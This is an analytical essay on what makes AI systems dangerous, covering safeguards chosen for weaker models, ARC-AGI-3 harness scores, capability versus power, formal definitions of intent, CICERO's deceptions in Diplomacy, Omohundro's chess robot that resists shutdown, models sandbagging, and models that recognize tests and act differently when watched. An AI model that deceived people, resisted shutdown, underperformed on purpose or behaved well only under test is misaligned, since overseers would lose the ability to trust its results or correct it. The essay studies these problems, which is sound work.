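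Good thought it more likely than not that the limit on machine intelligence was not low, but he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organize, as large companies can. A colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, warned him that experiments on small artificial networks could be very misleading about large ones, a problem that forecasters of language models now know well. The volume's editor added that some scientific problems might take even a very intelligent machine a long time to solve.

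In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea that AI could improve itself at an explosive rate. He argued that a better brain would not be enough, because intelligence also depends on the body, surroundings, tools and culture. He added that science already improves itself by producing the computers and methods that scientists use, yet he judged that its progress has been roughly linear despite exponential growth in resources. His argument about brains is weaker when applied to software, which a company can copy thousands of times and connect to any tool it owns. But those copies would face the same increasingly difficult problems as human scientists, so his argument about science is stronger.

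The philosopher David Thorstad developed that concern in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He cites economists who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chip density kept doubling because companies hired more researchers. The disagreement is over whether machine researchers could multiply fast enough to sustain progress in AI the same way, which the history of human research cannot settle.

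Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks would slow growth. If AI did 80% of the work of research ten times as fast, and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take 0.8/10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast machines could not speed it up more than fivefold if people still had to do the remaining fifth, such as waiting for experiments or deciding what to build. An explosion would require AI to take over nearly all the work, or people to find ways around the parts it could not do.

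Doubling times that keep shrinking would fit Good's argument but not confirm it, because more computing power, more staff or a new training method can also shorten them. AISI, for example, dates its faster cybersecurity trend from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. To show that AI is speeding up its own development, a company would need to measure how much of its progress would not have happened without work done by AI. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic looked for large gains of this kind when it assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported that early claims of them had not held up. That finding applies to one model at one company, and smaller gains could still add up over successive models.

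## Whether exceeding the intended level makes a system dangerous

A model that turns out to be better at hacking than its developers intended is more worrying than one that turns out to be better at Latin. Both exceed the intended level, so that alone cannot make a system dangerous. The best argument for worrying about the excess is that the developers chose their safeguards expecting a weaker system.

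### Safeguards chosen for a weaker system

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applies this argument to "frontier" models, highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A developer estimates what a model can do and chooses filters, tests and access rules to match. If the model can do more than the developer estimated, it lacks some of the safeguards it needs, and the developer doesn't know to add them. For example, a filter that blocks requests for nerve gas recipes gives no protection against an undetected ability to hack into power stations.

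Anderljung and colleagues conclude that safeguards should have the potential to deal with both known and unknown dangerous abilities. Some safeguards, such as checking who the users are or keeping a model off the internet, restrict everything the model can do, including things nobody has discovered yet. Laws, like filters, can miss unknown abilities. A rule for police forces or power companies covers users who are easy to identify, but an unexpected ability in a public model is also available to criminals.

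The mismatch can also appear after release. The paper compares a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools. Suppose a company releases a chatbot with suitable safeguards, and a customer trains it further on his own data and connects it to software that runs code. The system is now more capable, but its safeguards haven't changed. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessment when they learn something significant about a model's abilities, and to update the safeguards. This works only while the developer controls the model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

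A modest system with poor safeguards can be more dangerous than a strong one with good safeguards. Suppose two companies release models that can break into computer networks. The first company thought its weaker model could only write emails, so it let anyone use it. The second knew what its stronger model could do and gave it only to organizations it had vetted.

| | Modest model | Strong model |
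|---|---|---|
| Damage from each successful attack | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Attempted attacks each year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of attempts that the safeguards stop | 20% | 99% |
| Expected damage each year | $80 million | $1 million |

A successful attack with the strong model does 100 times as much damage, but the modest model does 80 times as much damage over the year. If the first company had known about the ability and copied the second company's precautions, the expected damage from its model would have been about $10,000.

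However, the damage would still be $80 million if the first company had known exactly what its model could do and had skimped on safeguards to save money. The harm comes from the gap between the model's ability and its safeguards, and surprise is only one cause of that gap. The argument is therefore more about unforeseen capabilities than unwanted ones, because a developer can prepare for a model that hacks if it expects that ability, even if it does not want it.

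An unexpected capability is most dangerous when nobody discovers it until the model is in general use. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the trend in cybersecurity, but Anthropic had tested it for hacking skills and limited who could use it.

### A criterion that depends on the developer's ambitions

Suppose two companies train identical models that can plan a cyberattack. One company wanted to build a superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost everything, and the other wanted a homework tutor. If a system were dangerous only when it exceeded its developer's intent, only the tutor would count as dangerous, even though both models can do the same things. The tutor's developer could even change that result by claiming it had wanted a superintelligence all along. A weapon that works as designed would also count as safe under this test.

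Anderljung and colleagues accept part of this consequence. Their definition of frontier AI leaves out narrow models built to be dangerous, such as the search program that listed 40,000 toxic compounds. They argue that existing laws should already cover such models because the harm is intended or at least foreseen, which also makes it easier to hold the developer liable. This may be a sensible way to divide the work among regulators, but it also means that a system can be dangerous without any unexpected ability.

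The criterion works better if it compares a system's ability with its safeguards instead of its developer's ambitions. A superintelligence built on purpose then counts as dangerous unless its safeguards can contain it. This version also depends on something outside the model, but risk always depends on the setting and the safeguards. The revised criterion still wrongly counts a weapon in its owner's hands as safe if every lock and safety catch works, even though the weapon can kill the people its owner aims at.

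Companies already take precautions over abilities they intended. Google trained its Gemini 4 Argon model to be good at defending computer systems, and it can find, confirm and repair critical software flaws without help, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. This ability did not exceed what Google planned, but Google still gave the model to a group of trusted defenders first, and said it needed stronger safeguards against misuse, among other things. These defenders get a version without the restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google's precautions depend on what the model can do and who is using it, so they would make just as much sense if the ability had been accidental.

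### Skill at one game and the ability to learn new ones

A system can exceed expectations at one task and be useless at everything else, like AlphaZero's chess network. OUPblog's *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think* lists the victories of Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and says they don't mean people should let computers make their important decisions.

François Chollet gave this objection a theoretical basis in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". He proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of how well it performs a particular task. A program may play chess brilliantly because it has practiced on millions of games, but that is no evidence that it would learn anything else quickly. On this view, surprisingly good performance matters much more when the task is unfamiliar to the system.

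Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of this ability. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or even how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. Later levels combine ideas from earlier levels. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private, partly to stop developers from training models on them.

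The score depends on how many actions the system needs, because a system that understands a game should need less trial and error. For each level, the score is

S = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number that a typical successful human tester took. The ratio h/a cannot count for more than 1.15, and a level the system fails to complete scores zero. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

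Suppose a typical tester needs 10 actions for each of the five levels. A system takes 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11%. A system with a very low score may therefore still have completed some levels. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that everyone can finish them all.

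The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37% in March 2026, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation's paper, as revised in April, gives 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, the best score was more than 100 times higher.

| Model | Date | Score on the private test games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
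| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

These scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a much better-known score of 99.9% for Astra, but it came from a different harness and isn't comparable with the others.

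### Why Astra has two scores

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. A model can keep notes from one turn to the next, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so the model can continue using earlier work.

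Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7% with the adapter. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

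Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the gap reflects both a better model and a different harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its launch coverage. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

The adapter is not cheating, though. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why he distinguishes them. Researchers built a harness around a few of the public games. With it, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness had supplied the strategy for the first game, so the high score was weak evidence of the model's own ability.

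Astra's score of 62.7% is the better measure of how much models have improved since March. But the 99.9% score matters more for choosing safeguards, because customers and attackers are free to use the better set-up. A developer who chose safeguards for the lower score would have made the mistake that Anderljung and colleagues warn about.

### How general the new ability is

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Despite Astra's success, the foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing happens until the player acts, while the real world is messier and more open-ended. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

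Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 did very well on a game with common rules but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test cannot show what Anthropic did. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later.

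The result would still be meaningful even if Astra had special training. Astra had to work out the rules of private games that differ considerably from the public ones, and with the adapter it used fewer actions than the typical successful tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would still need more exploration than people even when they could finish the games.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find a path, added rules for combat, modeled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Working out how an unfamiliar system behaves is useful for many tasks, including breaking into computer systems.

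Chollet's objection is still a good one against chess engines, but it is much weaker now against general-purpose models. Mythos Preview's hacking skill, if it came from general training, is further evidence of this. It is still uncertain how far these abilities carry over to open-ended work.

### Capability and power

A general ability does no harm until it affects something outside the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A model may plan bank transfers expertly, but it cannot move money unless someone connects it to an account.

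In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on this work, Narayanan describes the stages between a new ability and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations slowly adopt those products and adapt to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, partly because a capable system may be unreliable. An assistant that books the right flight nine times out of ten is capable of booking flights, but few companies would let it spend their money unsupervised.

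Narayanan and Kapoor think these delays give people time to decide what AI systems may do. They also think audits, monitoring, narrow permissions, automatic cut-offs and many other methods let people keep control of a system without understanding everything it does. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they believe that control stays mainly with people and organizations, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

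"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a system that follows instructions too literally would fail at small errands long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. It might, for example, steal paperclips because someone told it to fetch some quickly. If the paper is right, Wiener's bottle factory would go wrong only if its owner were unusually careless. Preventing misuse also depends partly on safeguards outside the model, such as email filters, because a model usually cannot tell whether a persuasive email is for an honest advertisement or a fraud. On this view, a system that exceeds its intended level is mainly a problem if people also give it too much access.

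One reply is that people will give it that access because it is capable. OpenAI's launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra* tells customers they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* says that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over even most of the decisions of an executive like Tim Cook, and asks what would then be left for human brains to do, though it admits it may misunderstand the view. The question is still a good one, because a person can officially be in charge without making any real decisions.

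Checking a system's work also becomes more expensive as the system does more. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 83 hours, the full-time work of about ten people. A company with two reviewers would have to let about 80% of the decisions through unchecked. A competitor that checked even fewer could charge less. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that accidents and lawsuits are expensive too, which should discourage such competition. That answer is less convincing when strangers, rather than the company, pay for the accidents.

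*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts much of what they say about delay, including that test scores don't always measure practical usefulness, that capable systems can be unreliable, and that adoption is slow where safety is critical. It mainly objects that they understate how much AI could eventually change. Slow adoption in hospitals also gives little protection against an individual who connects a new model to his employer's network right away.

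Testing a system on small tasks first is sensible but not sufficient, because models can behave differently in tests and in real use. Good behavior with a small budget is some evidence that a system will behave well with a large one, but the larger budget makes possible new actions that the earlier test could not have covered.

A more troubling reply is that a capable system might gain access that nobody meant to give it. Yudkowsky argued this from AlphaGo's victories. Go is much simpler than the real world and people know all its rules, yet professionals could not see why some of AlphaGo's moves were good even after it had played them. A human gatekeeper's brain is far more complicated than Go and much less well understood, so he concluded that a system of superior intelligence could find ways to influence its gatekeeper that people would neither predict nor recognize.

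An important weakness of the analogy is that AlphaGo had played an enormous number of games with clear results, while a system has no comparable way to practice escaping from a particular person. Yudkowsky also wrote that AlphaGo probably had no model of humans. Its skill at Go is therefore poor evidence that any system could manipulate people, though it does show that a person can watch a winning strategy without recognizing it.

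Hacking is a better example because the ability can itself provide access. Narrow permissions work only if the software that enforces them is secure, and Mythos Preview could turn many flaws in widely used software into working exploits. A system with that skill could gain more power than its owner had granted if it tried to get around its restrictions or someone told it to. But having the skill does not mean it would try. When Astra could run its own code in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out of its restricted environment.

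Defenders can use the same skill to repair flaws first, which is why Google gave them Argon before the public. Whether this helps enough depends on how quickly they can install the repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, but the difference protects people only as long as the system cannot defeat the controls that keep its capability from becoming power. An ordinary chess engine could not defeat them however much its chess improved, but a model that unexpectedly improved at hacking might, especially if its owner had chosen the controls for a model less skilled at hacking.

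## Intent as the criterion

A model that can defeat its controls is a threat only if someone directs it to do so or it tends to try on its own. This suggests a criterion based on intent, under which a system is dangerous if someone means to do harm with it or if the system itself has a harmful aim. Human intent is easier to judge than a system's aims, since courts judge it every day.

### Dangers that nobody intends

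Yampolskiy sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause and by timing. The cause may be a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or a change the system makes to itself. Each can operate before or after deployment.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment | Does a test of human intent catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a robot to kill people | A hacker reverses a sign, so a system for curing cancer tries to cause it | Yes |
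| By mistake | Designers give the parts of an objective the wrong weights | The system mishears a command | No |
| Environment | People run a program they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit that kept the system friendly | No |
| Independently | The system develops new aims while improving itself | The system behaves well for years while waiting to take over | No |

A test of human intent identifies only the deliberate cases, and to identify all of them it has to cover more people than the designers and users. Yampolskiy points out that a tester or even a janitor with access to the software could sabotage it.

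The deliberate cases may still matter most. Yampolskiy considers an AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can include every other kind of flaw. He adds that people who dismiss AI risk often argue that harmful side effects may never appear, an argument that doesn't apply to a machine built to kill. But his reasoning concerns the worst case and doesn't show that malicious systems will do the most harm in total. A mistake in a system that millions of people rely on could easily do more damage than a weapon that few people can build.

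Bad intentions are not enough to make a system dangerous either. A chess engine cannot help a user commit murder. When a system is capable of helping, it is hard to find out what the user wants before the harm occurs, because people such as the hackers who used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in 2025 have good reason to hide their intentions.

One could widen the test to include harm that people foresee but don't want. Lawyers call this indirect intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) repeats the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. He doesn't need anyone to die, but he knows that people almost certainly will. By this standard, a company that released a system knowing it would kill people would intend their deaths. The wider test catches some of the mistakes in the table, but only those somebody knew about. It would still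 clear the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who foresaw nothing.

### The intentional stance

It is harder to settle whether the system itself can intend anything. Samuel denied that a machine has a will, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, found a way to talk about a machine's aims without contradicting Samuel. Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, that a person might use to predict a chess computer's moves.

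Someone taking the physical stance predicts the machine's behavior from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the machine works as designed and follows its program. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent does better with the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain goals and information and asking what the most rational move would be.

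Dennett claimed that attributing beliefs and desires to the computer yields good predictions, often when nothing else does. He did not claim that the computer really has them. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent during a game and as wiring when it breaks down.

The predictions depend on attributing the right goal to the system. Someone could have predicted the behavior of OpenAI's boat well by assuming it wanted points, but would have been wrong about nearly everything it did if they assumed it wanted to finish the race. The stance therefore gives little protection against a system whose goal people have misjudged.

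Dennett's best-known example is a remark by the designer of one chess program about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program contained no statement that the queen should come out early, and the tendency resulted from many other calculations.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, worked out how this could happen. Suppose the program considers its weakest pieces first and moves on to stronger ones only if it finds no good move. That order ought to keep the queen at home. But if the program's scoring favors aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will reject everything else and reach the queen too soon. Or the program might use poor tactics for controlling the center, which good opponents exploit to draw the queen out, and Cummins says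 the goal of getting the queen out is then really the opponent's.

Cummins objects to calling any of this a belief. Even if the program contained an instruction to bring the queen out early, it would merely carry out the instruction, as a rubber band stretches when pulled. A belief is something a system can use as a premise in its reasoning and revise when the evidence changes.

This distinction affects what to expect next. If early queen moves are a by-product, a change in the scoring may end them, but if the program represents the early queen move as a goal and plans for it, it may find another route when one is blocked. A by-product can still be hard to detect, because inspectors who search the code for a bad aim will find nothing, and games against weak opponents may never bring the tendency out.

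### When an outcome counts as intended

Ward and colleagues define intent in a way that separates aims from by-products. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without water, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth.

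The full definition compares the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative π′ from a reference set of policies it could have followed. A "setting" is a particular way that the facts outside the agent's control might turn out. The agent intentionally causes an outcome O in a setting if three conditions hold:

1. O belongs to a set of outcomes Y, which may contain nothing else. Each outcome in Y has its own set of settings, and the setting in question is among those for O.
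2. E[U(π)] ≤ E[U(π′), with each outcome in Y fixed, in its settings, as π would have left it].
3. No smaller choice of outcomes or settings would satisfy the second condition.

U is the agent's utility, a number for how good a result is by the agent's own standards, and E is the average utility it expects given its beliefs. The larger set Y allows for agents that act for several reasons. For example, someone may give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and any one of these reasons alone might not have been enough.

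A chess sacrifice shows how the conditions work. Suppose a program can offer its queen, and the opponent's only legal reply is to take it with the king. This brings the king into the open, where the program can checkmate it with a rook. The program could instead play a quiet move that leads to a draw. If a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the sacrifice is worth 1 and the quiet move ½.

| Outcome assured even after the quiet move | What the quiet move would be worth | Did the program intend it? |
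|---|---|---|
| Checkmate | 1 | Yes |
| The king is in the open | 1, because the rook can still checkmate it | Yes, as a means |
| The program loses its queen | 0, because it gets nothing in return | No |

The third condition excludes the loss of the queen. If the king were in the open and the queen were also gone, the quiet move would again be worth 1, so the two outcomes together satisfy the second condition. But the exposed king is enough by itself, and the definition leaves out any outcome that isn't needed. The settings matter when luck is involved. If this opponent would have blundered into checkmate after the quiet move too, the program did not intentionally cause the win in this game.

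The answer also depends on how we model the situation. If the model of the situation contained a single event, "the king takes the queen", instead of two outcomes, that event would be a means to checkmate and therefore intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Ward and colleagues revised their earlier definition.

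Intent also depends on which alternatives an action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000, one that would impress his girlfriend and one that would please his parents. He takes the first. Compared with not working, he intends to earn the money and impress his girlfriend. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

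The definition leaves out side effects, which is its most important feature for judging danger. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire if something else were certain to wreck it. An AI system could likewise do enormous damage as a side effect. OpenAI's boat kept catching fire as it pursued points, and nothing suggests that the fires were part of its aim. A system can therefore cause harm without a harmful aim, and having an aim isn't enough to make a system dangerous, as the ordinary chess engine shows.

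### Testing for intent by changing the situation

Nobody can read a system's beliefs and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral definition of intent. If the system acts differently when a tester makes an outcome certain, that outcome was part of its reason for acting. The two definitions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy in every altered situation and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so.

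They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers later put the coin right in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it. On the original levels, both agents would have looked as if they were after the coin.

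Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation toward monkeys first.

In a harder case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two other possible explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have recognized them from the start, and the new wording changed how it weighed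 being helpful against being harmless, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The change in behavior is the same either way, but a developer would need to know which explanation is true, because better recognition would fix only the first problem.

### CICERO and the charge of deception

A well-known dispute about an AI system's intent concerns CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and tried to make honest. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced the program. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and don't have to keep their promises.

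CICERO had one module that chose moves and another that wrote messages. According to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, the training data came from 125,261 games that people played online, including their negotiations, and the module that chose moves also played against copies of itself. To make CICERO honest, Meta trained it on a "truthful" subset of the data and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

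Meta described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined game transcripts in *AI Deception* and disagreed. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, arguing that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

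They also found alliances that CICERO made and later broke. After CICERO went offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that Meta's original paper did not mention the deceptions. Meta replied that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy, a game well known for allowing lies.

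Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They say this does not require a system to have beliefs or goals. The transcripts are reasonable evidence of deception in that sense. Calling the deception "premeditated" is a stronger claim, and a few selected messages are weaker evidence for it, because a program that recalculated its plans before every message could in principle switch from attacking England to defending it and back again, and produce the same transcripts.

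One could apply Ward and colleagues' test by replaying the game with England already certain to leave the North Sea undefended. If CICERO no longer offered its protection, that would be evidence that the offer was a means to the attack. The story about the girlfriend can be explained without a plan, because CICERO learned to write from human players, who presumably account for their absences in such ways.

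Later research suggests that CICERO was less skilled at deceit than it had seemed. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that it was less deceptive and less persuasive than its human opponents, and won mainly because it chose its moves well. People also lied to it more once they realized it was an AI.

Meta's answer is fair as a point about danger, since a program that can only play Diplomacy cannot betray anyone outside the game, but it does not rebut the charge that CICERO deceived people. If Park and colleagues are right even in their weaker sense, the designers' wanting CICERO to be honest was not enough to make it honest, and their intent would be a poor guide to how a more capable system behaves.

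### A chess robot that resists being switched off

CICERO's deceptions look like bad faith, but Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" argued that a system could be dangerous without acting in bad faith. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It cannot win if it is switched off, so without special precautions it would resist being switched off. It would also try to acquire more computing power to play better, with no regard for anyone else's safety.

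Suppose the robot wins 90% of the games it finishes, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off during a game, which counts as a failure to win. If it allows this, it wins 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If it can prevent the interruption, it wins 90%. Resisting can therefore raise its win rate by up to 9 percentage points, and the goal of winning at chess gives it no reason not to resist.

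Ward and colleagues use a similar robot that fetches coffee. By their definition, it intends to prevent the shutdown, but only as a means, since it would have no reason to resist if it were certain to stay on. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its utility. An ordinary chess engine meets only the second condition, because being switched off would stop it from winning, but no chess move affects the switch. A robot with an arm, and enough knowledge of the world to connect the switch with losing, meets both.

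Omohundro's argument therefore applies to systems that can represent their own shutdown and act on it. Designers can also remove the chess robot's incentive to resist by scoring an interrupted game according to its chances of winning at that moment. The robot would then expect the same score whether or not somebody switched it off. But if an interrupted game counted as a win, the robot would have a reason to get itself switched off. Yampolskiy lists the failure to make a system accept correction among design mistakes, so on his view the robot's resistance, though an aim of its own, results from its makers' error.

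### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, thinks that fears of this sort confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. People want to dominate rivals because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, but engineers don't need to give an intelligent machine that desire. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, writing that AI did not have to survive natural selection and so doesn't need the survival instinct that makes people want to dominate others.

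This is a good reply to stories about machines that come to hate their makers, and to the passage in which Wiener compared machines to clever slaves. But it hardly weakens Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot has no wish to dominate anyone and no survival instinct. It resists being switched off because staying on helps it win. Omohundro could even accept Pinker's premise that intelligence can serve any goal, since he argues that the same means are useful for many different goals.

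Pinker separately answers the fear that a machine might pursue an innocent goal destructively. He says this scenario requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also requires an AI that is brilliant but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. The first point has some force, though a system can do serious harm with control over much less than the universe. The second fits badly with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something, which would allow a machine to understand what people want without wanting it too. Such a machine might flood a town to keep a reservoir at the right level, even though it understood that nobody wanted this.

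The claim about natural selection is also less reassuring for language models than for chess robots, because language models learn from text by people who did evolve and who write about ambition, revenge and fear of death. CICERO's excuse about the girlfriend is a trivial example of a program picking up a human habit it had no use for. A model might pick up more harmful habits in the same way, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

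### Measuring a model's aims

In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tested how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. The researchers measured each model's skill on the parts of a task, estimated how well it should do on the whole task if it used that skill fully, and compared the estimate with its actual result. Most models fell short of the estimate, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. A high score would not itself be a bad sign, because people want a diligent assistant. The test does not detect goals that nobody gave the model.

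Tests for deception are meant to get closer to that. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as Park and colleagues' paper, borrows its definition of deception from research on animal signaling. It claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. The claim is hard to test because, if a system stays honest, one can always say that the incentive was too weak or the trigger was missing.

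Many tests evaluate only a model's final answer. *Contrastive representation learning for self-supervised deception detection in edge LLMs* describes newer tests that also examine the reasoning a model writes before it answers. One of them, DeceptionBench, has 180 scenes and covers behavior such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Written reasoning can reveal a plan that the final answer does not show, as it did with some of the models that tampered with chess games in 2025.

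A model's stated reasoning may not be the real cause of its answer. Park and colleagues describe a model that gave an elaborate explanation for naming a particular crime suspect, although measurements showed that it had chosen by race. A tendency may also be absent from the reasoning, just as Dennett's chess program tended to bring its queen out early although no line of its code mentioned doing so. Some researchers therefore look for patterns of activity inside the model that might indicate whether it represents a statement as true, regardless of its output.

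A model that recognizes a test is a problem for nearly all these methods. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discussed this as a future possibility. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured it by asking models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models were less likely to act covertly when their reasoning showed that they thought they were being tested.

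Even if a model recognizes only some tests, the results can be very misleading. Suppose that a model deceives people in 10% of real cases, never deceives anyone when it recognizes a test, and recognizes 80% of tests. It will deceive in only 2% of tests, so a run of 100 tests has about a 13% chance of showing no deception. If the model could not recognize tests, that chance would be less than 1 in 30,000.

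A model can behave differently during a test without planning to deceive its examiners. Volkswagen's cars polluted less during official tests because their software detected the tests, and the intent was entirely the company's. The self-copying programs that Charles Ofria tried to slow down evolved to stop copying during his test, though nobody intended it. In both cases the test results were wrong, which is all that matters to someone deciding whether a system is safe to release.

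Ward and colleagues' method may have the same problem, because a message that makes an outcome certain may also make the situation look artificial. More realistic tests would help, and so would monitoring models in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognize. But monitoring can reveal a harmful aim only after people have started to rely on the model.

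## Autonomy as the criterion

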